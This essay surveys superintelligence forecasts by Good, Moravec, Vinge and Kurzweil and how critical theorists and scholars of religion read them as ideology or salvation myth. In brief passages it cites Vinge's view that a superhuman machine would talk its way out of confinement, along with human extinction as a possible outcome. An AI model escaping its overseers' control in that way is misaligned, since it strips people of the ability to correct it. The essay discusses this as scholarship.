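# Critical readings of transhumanist forecasts of machine superintelligence as ideology

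## What Kurzweil and other futurists forecast

Since the 1960s, a handful of mathematicians, engineers and inventors have forecast that machines will become more intelligent than people, and that human life will then change beyond recognition. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers before joining Google. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045. He thinks people will then decide for themselves how long to live.

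The forecasts developed alongside transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Computer scientists have disputed the forecast dates. Critical theorists and scholars of religion, technology and race have gone further and read the forecasts as an ideology. In their view, the forecasts are a salvation story in technical language that presents human choices as inevitable and serves the people who build the machines. Whether that reading is fair depends a good deal on what the forecasters wrote, and they differ on several important points.

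### Good, Moravec and Vinge

The later writers share an argument that comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. Later writers say "superintelligence", and usually mean something slightly weaker: a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

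Good's argument is conditional. It gives no reason to expect a first ultraintelligent machine, and it assumes that each generation can improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Good separately thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil (2005) uses Good's passage as an epigraph to *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, but ends the quotation just before the proviso.

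Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) by tracking progress in robots and the computers that run them. The title refers to intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's offspring and expected to inherit the future. In *Robot* (1999), he called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", which would learn human skills and share human goals and values. Moravec also described how a surgeon might move a living person's mind from the brain into a computer, a procedure now known as mind uploading. This is a side matter in his account, in which the lineage would continue whether or not individual people survived.

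Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the coming event the name that stuck. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about:

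- someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind;
- the link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Most of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the steady growth in computing power that Moravec had charted. He argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be sudden. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads and natural selection can only try them out in the world. A mind that ran such trials far faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. Vinge thought existing models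 of the future would be useless beyond that point. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge believed he meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. There would be very powerful machines and a golden age of sorts, and then progress would end. But if the Singularity is possible, Vinge saw no way to prevent it, because every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that any country forbidding it leaves it to someone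 else.

Vinge lists the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. He also doubts that anyone could confine a superhuman machine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will eventually talk his way out. Even the best case, in which immortality is achievable, troubles him. A mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that kept growing would in time have little in common with the person it started as. He concludes that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

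### Kurzweil's books and dates

Kurzweil adopted the word "singularity" and gave it a timetable, a history of the universe and a much warmer tone. In *Celebrating* (2020), a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls that his first book, which he wrote in the 1980s, ended by predicting that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave a specific year, predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. The book also described life after the test, and a press article, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), highlighted his picture of computers that have sophisticated emotions and demand civil rights.

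*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the book that most critics have in view. Kurzweil defines the Singularity there as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He fits it into a history of six epochs, in each of which evolution uses the means of the epoch before to store and process information in a new way:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
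2. Biology: DNA holds it, and living things evolve.
3. Brains: animals hold it in patterns of nerve connections.
4. Technology: people hold it in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with human technology, with which the Singularity begins.
6. "The universe wakes up": intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into a medium for computation.

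Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. He insists that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would then enter the brain's capillaries, connect its neurons to machines and help to reverse ageing. People would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. By the end of the century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

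Nearly twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his main dates, 2029 for the Turing test and about 2045 for the Singularity. To make the first date checkable, he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules that he describes as much harder than other versions of the test. He still places humanity in the fourth epoch, with the Turing test leading to the fifth. His account of how humans will merge with machines has changed slightly. He forecasts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied their mental capacity many millions of times. In this forecast, artificial intelligence never becomes a rival to its users because it becomes part of them.

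### The law of accelerating returns

All the dates are based on one generalisation, which Kurzweil (2001) calls the law of accelerating returns and sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

Kurzweil argues that each stage of evolution uses methods produced by the previous stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and the exponent itself grows. In his account, this pattern holds for both biological evolution and the technology developed by one of its products, humans. Any particular technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. A new technique then takes over, and overall growth continues.

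Kurzweil's main evidence is the price of computation. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by their speed per thousand dollars, and found that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive techniques: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, as describing only the latest of the five. He expected it to run out by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take its place. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001 and 2005.

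A small model in the appendix of the 2005 book shows why growth of this kind might be expected. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, lets V stand for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available, dW/dt = bV. Put together, these give dW/dt = abW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(abt). Next let spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, N = N₀e^(ct), and let it speed up the growth of knowledge, dW/dt = bNV. The solution is now

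W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)],

an exponential with another exponential inside it. This is the "double exponential" that Kurzweil sees in his data.

The quantities in the model stay finite at every date. Kurzweil notes that a slightly stronger assumption, dW/dt = W², would make knowledge infinite at a definite moment, which would be a mathematical singularity. He rejects this assumption because matter and energy appear to be finite and the data fit the double exponential. He therefore uses "Singularity" as a metaphor for growth so steep that it looks vertical to people who have not merged with their machines.

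Kurzweil is also relaxed about errors in his estimates because computing power grows exponentially in his forecast. In 2001 he put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. If that estimate is a thousand times too low and computing power doubles every year, computers would need only about ten more years to match the brain.

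### Twenty thousand years in a century

Based on this law, Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Take the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per calendar year. After one decade it is 2, after two it is 4, and by 2100 it has doubled ten times and stands at 1,024. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its close, the century comes to

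10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This sum is a reconstruction, but the same method yields two more of Kurzweil's figures. Applied backwards to the twentieth century, it gives 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512), or just under 20 years, the figure in the 2005 book (the 2001 essay has about 25). Kurzweil also says that a century's worth of progress from 2000 will take only 25 calendar years, and 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 is exactly 100. His remark that the first twenty years' worth would take until 2014 does not fit, since the method gives 2010.

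Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates the total, because the rate is lower for nearly all of the decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which equals (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230 years. By any of these methods, the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings separate them.

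The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that progress has an overall rate and that this rate doubles every decade. Kurzweil supports it with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily, from two billion years between the first life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. To answer the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the trend, he combined fifteen lists by different compilers, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same pattern. Critics' objections to this way of reading history are related to the charge that the forecasts present progress as inevitable.

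### How the forecasters stand to transhumanism

Transhumanism is a view about what people *should* do, so holding it doesn't require expecting anything in particular to happen. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2045 may also dread it. The forecasters combine values and predictions differently, although critics often treat them as one school.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long at Oxford, is a self-described transhumanist who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and has defended the movement's aims in print. Yet his best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is mostly about how an intelligence explosion could go wrong and destroy humanity, and he does not commit to a date. Moravec gave transhumanists some of their favourite ideas, especially mind uploading, but he wrote as a roboticist describing where machines were heading. In his forecast, humanity's heirs are robots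 rather than improved people.

Kurzweil declines the label "transhumanist" and calls himself a "singularitarian", which he defines as someone who understands the coming changes and has thought about what they mean for his or her own life. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a more demanding definition in 2000, under which a singularitarian believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. Kurzweil's dislike of the word "transhumanist" fits with his view of what a human being is. He writes that ours is the species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach", so he thinks a civilisation of mostly nonbiological minds would remain human, and in many ways be more human than the present one. He is still a transhumanist by the definition given above, since he thinks people should use technology to overcome ageing, death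 and the limits of the brain.

### Five separate claims

Kurzweil's forecast contains at least five claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Readers still tend to accept or reject the forecast as a whole.

1. Machines will match people at most intellectual work.
2. They will do so by a given date.
3. An explosion of intelligence will follow.
4. People will then escape the limits of biology.
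5. This will be good.

The machine in the first claim is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ. Kurzweil's standard is a demanding form of the Turing test. A machine that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would reveal that it wasn't human. He thinks that by the time machines pass, they will be far beyond the best humans in most fields.

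Good's estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century was wrong, but this does not refute the rest of his argument.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil describe the intelligence explosion in similar terms but understand it differently. Good and Vinge see it as a new kind of event that begins when machines start to design machines. Kurzweil also expects machines to rewrite their own designs, in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow, but he sees this as the continuation of a curve that has been rising since life began. In his account, the curve can keep rising only if machines improve themselves, because human minds would otherwise become the bottleneck. He also argues, without relying on self-improvement, that a machine that reached the human level would immediately far surpass it, because machines can copy a learned skill to one another in seconds and people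 cannot.

The fourth claim is about people rather than machines, and it does not follow from the first. Even if a computer can do a scientist's work, it may not be possible to wire a neocortex to the cloud, reverse ageing or move a mind out of its brain. Someone could consistently expect AGI within a few years and also expect to grow old and die in the usual way. Vinge accepts the first three claims and still counts human extinction among the possible outcomes. Kurzweil supports the fourth claim with further premises about nanobots, brain scanning and what makes a person the same person over time. Good's explosion argument does not depend on these further premises. Superintelligent machines might solve the problems involved for us, but only if the problems have solutions and the machines, or their owners, choose to work on them for everyone's benefit.

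The reverse combination is also possible. Vinge's fourth route relies on biology alone, and someone who hopes that medicine will stop ageing need not have an opinion about thinking machines.

Kurzweil holds the fifth claim with more reservations than his reputation suggests. In the 2005 book he calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says it will also give people more power to act on their destructive inclinations. In an imagined conversation at the end of the first chapter, a woman named Molly suspects that the machines of the future will keep her as a revered pet, and the assurances she gets do not quite convince her. By 2024 he had made the good outcome explicitly conditional. If people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, he writes, life will change profoundly for the better, and if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He nonetheless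 thinks going ahead is a duty. Billions of people suffer from disease and poverty, he argues in the anniversary essays, and no one could tell cancer patients that research must stop because terrorists might misuse the results.

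## What it means to call a forecast ideology

Critics rarely assess Kurzweil's five claims one at a time. They call the whole forecast ideology, and their criticism depends on what they mean by the word. In everyday use, it means a political creed, usually one the speaker doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) records so many other uses that they may not share a single concept. In the critical sense, which is the relevant one here, an ideology is a set of beliefs that someone faults for how it arose, how its holders justify it, or the domination it supports.

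According to Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the French aristocrat Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror, as the name for a science of ideas that would rid people of superstition. Napoleon, who found its practitioners a nuisance and even blamed them for his defeat in Russia, turned the word into an insult.

### From Marx to Althusser

*The German Ideology*, an 1846 manuscript by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, argues that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas, so its ideas prevail. Marx and Engels added that a class rising to power has to present its own interest as everyone's. They did not think this was simply a fraud. Marx wrote in a marginal note that the illusion of a common interest is true at first, because the rising class really does have much in common with the others who live under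 the old rulers. The two also mocked historians who treat later events as the purpose of earlier ones, as if America had been discovered to bring on the French Revolution. The same complaint applies to Kurzweil's six epochs, in which atoms, DNA and brains lead up to the thinking machine.

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Engels, although most people associate it with Marx. McCarney, in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, traces it to a letter Engels wrote in 1893, ten years after Marx's death. In it, Engels explained that the ideological thinker reasons consciously but doesn't know the real motives that drive him. Marx never worked out a theory of ideology. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three sketches of one in his writings (ideology as a superstructure, as the rulers' ideas and as false consciousness), which may not be compatible.

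Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx, extended the criticism to reason itself. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in American exile during the Second World War, they argued that the Enlightenment had set out to free people from myth by mastering nature, and that the same calculating reason then became a means of mastering people. People can use this kind of reason to work out how to reach a goal, but not to judge whether the goal is worth reaching. It eventually turns back into myth, because people come to accept the existing order as an unalterable fact, much as their ancestors accepted fate. Horkheimer and Adorno were not simply hostile to science, and Feenberg stresses in *Mediation is Message* that the School criticised reason in the hope of saving something from the Enlightenment.

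In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the School, examined what this meant for democratic politics. He summarised the work's themes in a lecture the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*. He starts by separating technical questions from practical ones. A technical question, such as how to make a chip faster, takes the goal as given and concerns the best means of reaching it. Practical questions concern the rules and goals people want to live by, such as whether machines should do most of a society's work and who should own them.

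Habermas argued that by the 1960s, governments in the rich capitalist countries had taken responsibility for keeping the economy stable, and politics had become largely a matter of solving technical problems. Experts can solve these without a public debate, which might even get in their way because citizens could question arrangements that the experts take for granted. But citizens need a reason to accept their exclusion, and Habermas, following the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, thought that science and technology now provided it. Economic growth depends on technical progress, which seems to follow its own laws, so society seems to have no choice but to adapt. He considered this picture false because social interests still determine the direction and pace of research.

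Habermas's account only partly fits the forecasts. He thought technocratic thinking was in one respect less ideological than older doctrines because it no longer contained a picture of the good life, but Kurzweil's forecast contains a vivid one. If Kurzweil's readers stop asking practical questions, it may be partly because he promises them so much, and not only because he presents progress as a law.

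Louis Althusser, a French Marxist philosopher, was more interested in how a doctrine takes hold of people. Althusser (1970) defined ideology as the imaginary relationship of individuals to their real conditions of existence, and he located it in practices such as kneeling and shaking hands as much as in ideas. He rejected the older explanation that priests and despots had invented "Beautiful Lies" to keep people obedient. He called the way ideology works interpellation. When a policeman calls "Hey, you there!" in the street, the person who turns round accepts, by turning, that he is the one meant. In Althusser's longer example, a Christian called Peter learns who made him, what his place in the world is and what he must do to be saved. He recognises himself in this description and then behaves accordingly without being forced.

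Kurzweil calls himself a "singularitarian", which looks like a role of this kind. Bendle's *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology* (2002) applies Althusser's concept of interpellation to the whole movement. But Althusser believed that everyone lives in ideology, including himself and his readers, so showing that a forecast gives people a role to recognise themselves in does not yet show that anything is wrong with the forecast. A doctor who tells a patient that she is diabetic also gives her a new role, and the diagnosis may be correct.

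### Origin, justification and function

Raymond Geuss, a philosopher at Cambridge, brought some order to all this in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton reprints. He sets aside the neutral sense in which every human group has an ideology, simply because its members have beliefs and habits. In the critical sense, he finds three grounds on which people fault a set of beliefs:

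- its justification: the evidence doesn't support the beliefs, or their holders mistake what kind of beliefs they are;
- its function: the beliefs help to keep an unjust or oppressive arrangement going;
- its origin: the beliefs come from a source, or from motives, that discredit them.

Under justification, Geuss describes several mistakes that have little to do with getting facts wrong. People may present a value judgement as a statement of fact, take a product of human activity for a natural process outside their control (called naturalisation elsewhere in this literature), take one group's interest for everyone's, or overlook that a belief is self-fulfilling. For example, if employers think the members of some group are lazy and treat them accordingly, the members may become lazy, and the employers will think they were right all along. Geuss sees nothing wrong with a self-fulfilling belief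 as long as its holders know it is self-fulfilling. The forecast that machines will soon match people could fulfil itself if it attracts the money and talent needed to make it come true. It would then be correct, but it would still mislead anyone who thought the outcome had never depended on people's decisions.

On function, Geuss points out that a belief can stabilise an arrangement without justifying it. People who think their rulers are strong and ruthless will probably not rebel, but they have no reason to think the rulers are in the right. He finds origin the most puzzling of the three grounds, for reasons explained below.

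Geuss's grounds also help to distinguish ideology from error and lying. An error is a false belief, and better information will usually correct it. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was an error, and explaining it requires no theory of society. An ideology, by contrast, might contain no false beliefs and work by diverting attention from a conflict. A liar knows that what he says is untrue, whereas Engels's ideologist deceives himself. An executive who tells investors that superintelligence is two years away without believing it is lying. If he has come to believe it because his company's share price depends on it, his belief begins to count as ideology.

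A myth is a story that a community uses to make sense of its place in the world, and many myths do no political harm. A religion adds rituals and institutions, and may prop up a regime or help to bring one down. A forecast is therefore not ideological merely because it resembles a religion. Scholars of science and technology also use a more neutral term, "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009. It means, roughly, a shared vision of a desirable future that a society builds into its institutions and expects science and technology to deliver. Calling the Singularity ideology is an accusation, but someone can study it as an imaginary without taking a view on whether people are right to believe in it.

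The accusation is also meant to free people. Geuss, quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), describes a critical theory as one that makes people aware of hidden coercion, so that they can free themselves from it and work out where their true interests lie. This raises the question of who decides what those interests are, and forecasters may well not share the critic's standards. One way to avoid this difficulty is immanent critique, which measures a doctrine by values that its own adherents profess. Eagleton defends the method against the objection that nobody can stand outside a culture to judge it, arguing that a critic can start from contradictions inside the culture. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, uses immanent critique to test transhumanism by the inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning that its leading advocates claim for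 it.

Immanent critique suits the forecasts particularly well, because Kurzweil claims to base his on data. Anyone who checks his dated predictions, or asks whether his list of milestones supports his curve, is holding him to his own standard. The method can't show that the standard is a good one. An adherent who learns that his doctrine fails by one of its own values can also respond by giving up the value.

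### The argument in five premises

The critics differ in emphasis and seldom set out their case step by step. Most versions of the transcendence-ideology argument use some of the following five premises, and Bendle puts forward all of them in some form.

1. The forecasts tell a salvation story, in which a coming transformation delivers people from the body and from death.
2. They rest on a contestable picture of the mind, as information that could run on any suitable hardware.
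3. They present the results of human choices as fate.
4. They serve particular interests, above all those of the people who build and finance the machines.
5. The people who believe them are more confident than the evidence allows.

The critics conclude that the forecasts offer an imaginary escape from body, death and politics, and thereby justify existing power.

In Geuss's terms, most of the premises concern justification. The picture of the mind may be wrong, the talk of fate is a case of naturalisation, and excessive confidence is a fault in anyone's reasoning. The premise about interests concerns function. The salvation story is harder to classify. It may be a claim about origin, that the forecasters adopted a religious pattern without noticing, or it may only be a claim about resemblance, which by itself is not a criticism.

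The premises about fate and salvation would also support existing power in different ways. Someone who thinks the machines are coming whatever anyone does has a reason not to bother opposing them, like Geuss's subjects under their ruthless rulers, while someone who thinks the machines will abolish death has a reason to want them, and perhaps to forgive much of what their makers do in the meantime. Only the second person has anything like a justification for that power, so a critic who shows that people feel resigned to it has not shown that they approve of it.

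The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. The premise about interests establishes that certain people benefit from the forecasts. To conclude that the forecasts justify those people's power, one must also show that somebody accepts or tolerates that power partly because of the forecasts. Whether anyone does is an empirical question that a close reading of Kurzweil's books can't settle.

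If the premises hold and evidence closes the gap, readers would have good reason to discount the forecasters' confidence and to look for evidence from people with less at stake. They would also have reason to treat the speed and direction of AI development as open to political decision, and to ask who gains from the present course.

They would have much less reason to conclude that the forecasts are false, and how much less depends on the claim. If a mind is not the kind of thing that can run on a computer, mind uploading fails, although a machine without a mind might still do a scientist's work. If progress depends on choices, a forecast date is only as reliable as the forecaster's guess about what people will choose. If the gains go mainly to the owners of the machines, the claim that all this will be good is harder to defend. But these premises barely weaken the claim that machines will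 match people at most intellectual work. Only the premise about overconfidence bears on it directly, and overconfident forecasters can still be right.

### An umbrella seller forecasts rain

Rejecting a belief as false merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Geuss accepts an unsavoury history as a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual, but not as a reason to reject it.

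Geuss leaves room for one possible exception, in which people hold a belief only because of a motive they could not admit to themselves. If the motive came to light, they would see that they had no reason for the belief. He is not sure that such cases exist. Even if they do, the holders would lose their reason for believing, but the belief might still be true.

A debunking argument is a more careful way of using a belief's origin against it. Its premises are that whatever causes a person to hold the belief would do so whether or not the belief were true, and that no independent evidence supports it. If both premises are correct, the person is not justified in holding the belief, though it may still be true.

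A forecaster's motive can make a forecast uninformative without making it false. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, and an umbrella seller announces rain every morning because he wants to sell umbrellas. It would be a genetic fallacy to conclude from his motive that the day will stay dry. But passers-by would be right to think they learn nothing from the announcement, since he would make it in any weather. The chance of rain is 30 per cent both before and after they hear it. If it does rain, the seller is correct that day, but he had no more idea of the weather than on the 70 days when he was wrong.

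Suppose the umbrella seller now has a barometer and pays some attention to it. He announces rain on 27 of the 30 wet days but also, because he still wants to sell umbrellas, on 14 of the 70 dry ones. Since 27 of his 41 announcements are correct, the chance of rain after an announcement is about 66 per cent. When he keeps quiet, it is only about 5 per cent. His financial interest biases him, but he is still well worth listening to. The value of his forecasts depends on how much they change with the weather. A customer who owns a reliable barometer can ignore him, because her evidence is independent of his motives.

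The philosopher Jon Elster, in an essay that Eagleton also reprints, adds a case that falls between these two. A man is sure he is about to be promoted. The signs are excellent, but he wants the promotion so much that he would be just as sure without them. He has good reasons for his belief but does not hold it for those reasons. Elster concludes that nobody can detect wishful thinking by comparing a belief with the evidence, and that one has to find out how the person came to hold it. More important here, exposing the man's wishful thinking tells us nothing about his chances of promotion.

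To debunk Kurzweil's forecast in this way, a critic would have to show that he would have predicted much the same thing if the price of computation had stopped falling decades ago. His hope for a longer life, however strong, doesn't show this on its own. Vinge's forecast is even harder to debunk, because he described in advance how it could fail. The critic would also have to address independent evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do, because the results don't depend on why anyone hoped for the Singularity. These tests bear on the claim about intellectual work, but hardly at all on mind uploading.

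The same test applies to the critics. A scholar who has built a career on exposing the illusions of technology might have found one in these forecasts regardless of the evidence. Althusser remarked that people accuse only others of being in ideology, although he exempted Marxists and followers of Spinoza.

### When a benefit explains a belief

Critics often go further and suggest that the forecasts are widespread *because* they benefit technology companies and their investors. This is a functional explanation, which explains a belief's existence or survival by one of its effects. It is a much stronger claim than saying that the forecasts benefit these groups, since a belief can benefit a group without that benefit explaining why the belief exists or survives.

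Elster insists that explaining a belief by its benefits requires a feedback mechanism, a series of causes that leads from the benefit back to the belief. Suppose a whole town expects more rain than it gets, and the umbrella trade profits. The profit alone doesn't explain the belief. But there is a mechanism if the trade sponsors the local newspaper's weather column and the editor drops any forecaster who predicts too much sunshine. This mechanism could work even if every forecaster were sincere.

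Elster takes an example from the Norwegian scholar Tove Stang Dahl, who studied two rival schools of criminology, one French and one Italian. Elster judges that neither had much scientific merit. Both schools needed the cooperation of judges and prison experts, and the French school won because the Italian one was too deterministic for them, since it makes little sense to punish people who have no free will. Elster thinks interests can have this influence where theories are hard to test, because funders can then decide which ones survive. Forecasts made in the 2020s about the 2040s are hard to test in this way.

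A mechanism of this sort could explain why the forecasts spread, but not where they came from. Good and Vinge wrote before the AI companies were founded, so the benefit to those companies can't have motivated them. A critic would need to show something more specific, for instance that investors favour founders who talk about superintelligence, or that companies hire and promote believers, and that the forecasts would lose support if this stopped.

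The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster was asking for too much. He held that a functional explanation can be sound before anyone knows the mechanism, provided that, as a general law, beliefs of this kind appear where they would have this effect. Elster replied that without the mechanism it is very hard to tell such a law from a coincidence, and that perhaps no explanation in history had met Cohen's conditions. Some on the left have given up on the whole approach. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, calls one current version, in which ideology serves a system of power by hiding people's political agency from them, "worthless" as an account of domination. Critics have long made a related complaint that in Althusser's theory ideology always succeeds in holding society together. Pippa, who went back to the original manuscript of Althusser's essay, disputes that reading.

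Beliefs that people form out of self-interest often don't serve that interest. A man who is sure he will be promoted, for example, may become so insufferable that he loses the promotion. Doctrines that too obviously suit the upper classes tend not to convince anyone else, and Elster thinks the rich do better when the poor come up with their own justification. He takes this idea from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that dependants in the ancient world worked out for themselves why they needed their masters, without propaganda from above. Similarly, people who did not want to die may have spread the idea of the Singularity for their own reasons, and the companies may have come across it later and found it useful.

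## Transcendence as a religious story

The hope of escaping death is much older than computers, and several scholars of religion think Moravec and Kurzweil have given it a traditional Jewish and Christian form. Science-fiction writers have made the same point as a joke. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) has a line about "the Rapture for nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled a novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). According to the doctrine of the Rapture, believers will suddenly rise into immortal bodies and everyone else will stay behind. The preacher John Darby began to spread this belief in the 1830s, and many American evangelicals still hold it.

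The joke needs only a resemblance. Most of the scholars claim something stronger, that the forecasts resemble salvation religion because they descend from it.

### Noble's thousand years

David F. Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, traced the religious story back furthest. *The Religion of Technology* (1997) follows Western enthusiasm for machines from the ninth century, when Christian thinkers first connected the useful arts with redemption. The philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, for example, thought the crafts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. According to Kirkus Reviews, Noble found two early motives for advancing knowledge: the belief that the world would soon end, and the hope of regaining what people had known in Eden. His account extends to modern AI researchers who "wax eloquent" about immortality and resurrection by machine, a phrase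 quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of the book.

The Metanexus *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that Noble may have cause and effect the wrong way round. On this account, people wanted better tools anyway, but in a Christian society they had to show that true religion approved, or others would suspect them of worldliness and even magic. If so, Noble's explanation is wrong even though his quotations are accurate. Chinese inventors produced printing, gunpowder and the compass without any doctrine of Adam's fall, which also counts against his explanation. Noble could answer that he was explaining why the West exalts technology, not why people invent things. But his thesis covers medieval monks and moon rockets as well as AI, so it explains little that is specific to Kurzweil.

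### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, compared the forecasts with a group of texts that includes 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. Their writers expected God to defeat evil very soon, replace this world with a perfect one, and give the saved new bodies. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three elements that these texts share with popular books on robotics: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there. A later summary, *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019), lists a divided universe first, ahead of these elements. The passages in the right-hand column come mostly from *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010).

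| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil are at war, and sin taints human beings | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back; a person is a pattern that a machine could carry |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly and forget quickly; for Moravec, the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst part of dying |
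| A new world | God founds a transcendent kingdom | Moravec's robots leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought"; Kurzweil's universe wakes up |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Minds move into machines, and in virtual surroundings, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine" |

Geraci adds closer parallels. Both futurists think a powerful enough computer could bring back the dead by simulating them in full detail. Both treat the outcome as settled in advance, with evolution taking the place of God's plan. The timetable also has two stages, as in Revelation, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces it. In Moravec's *Robot*, machines first keep people in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to Eden, and biological life later gives way to something else.

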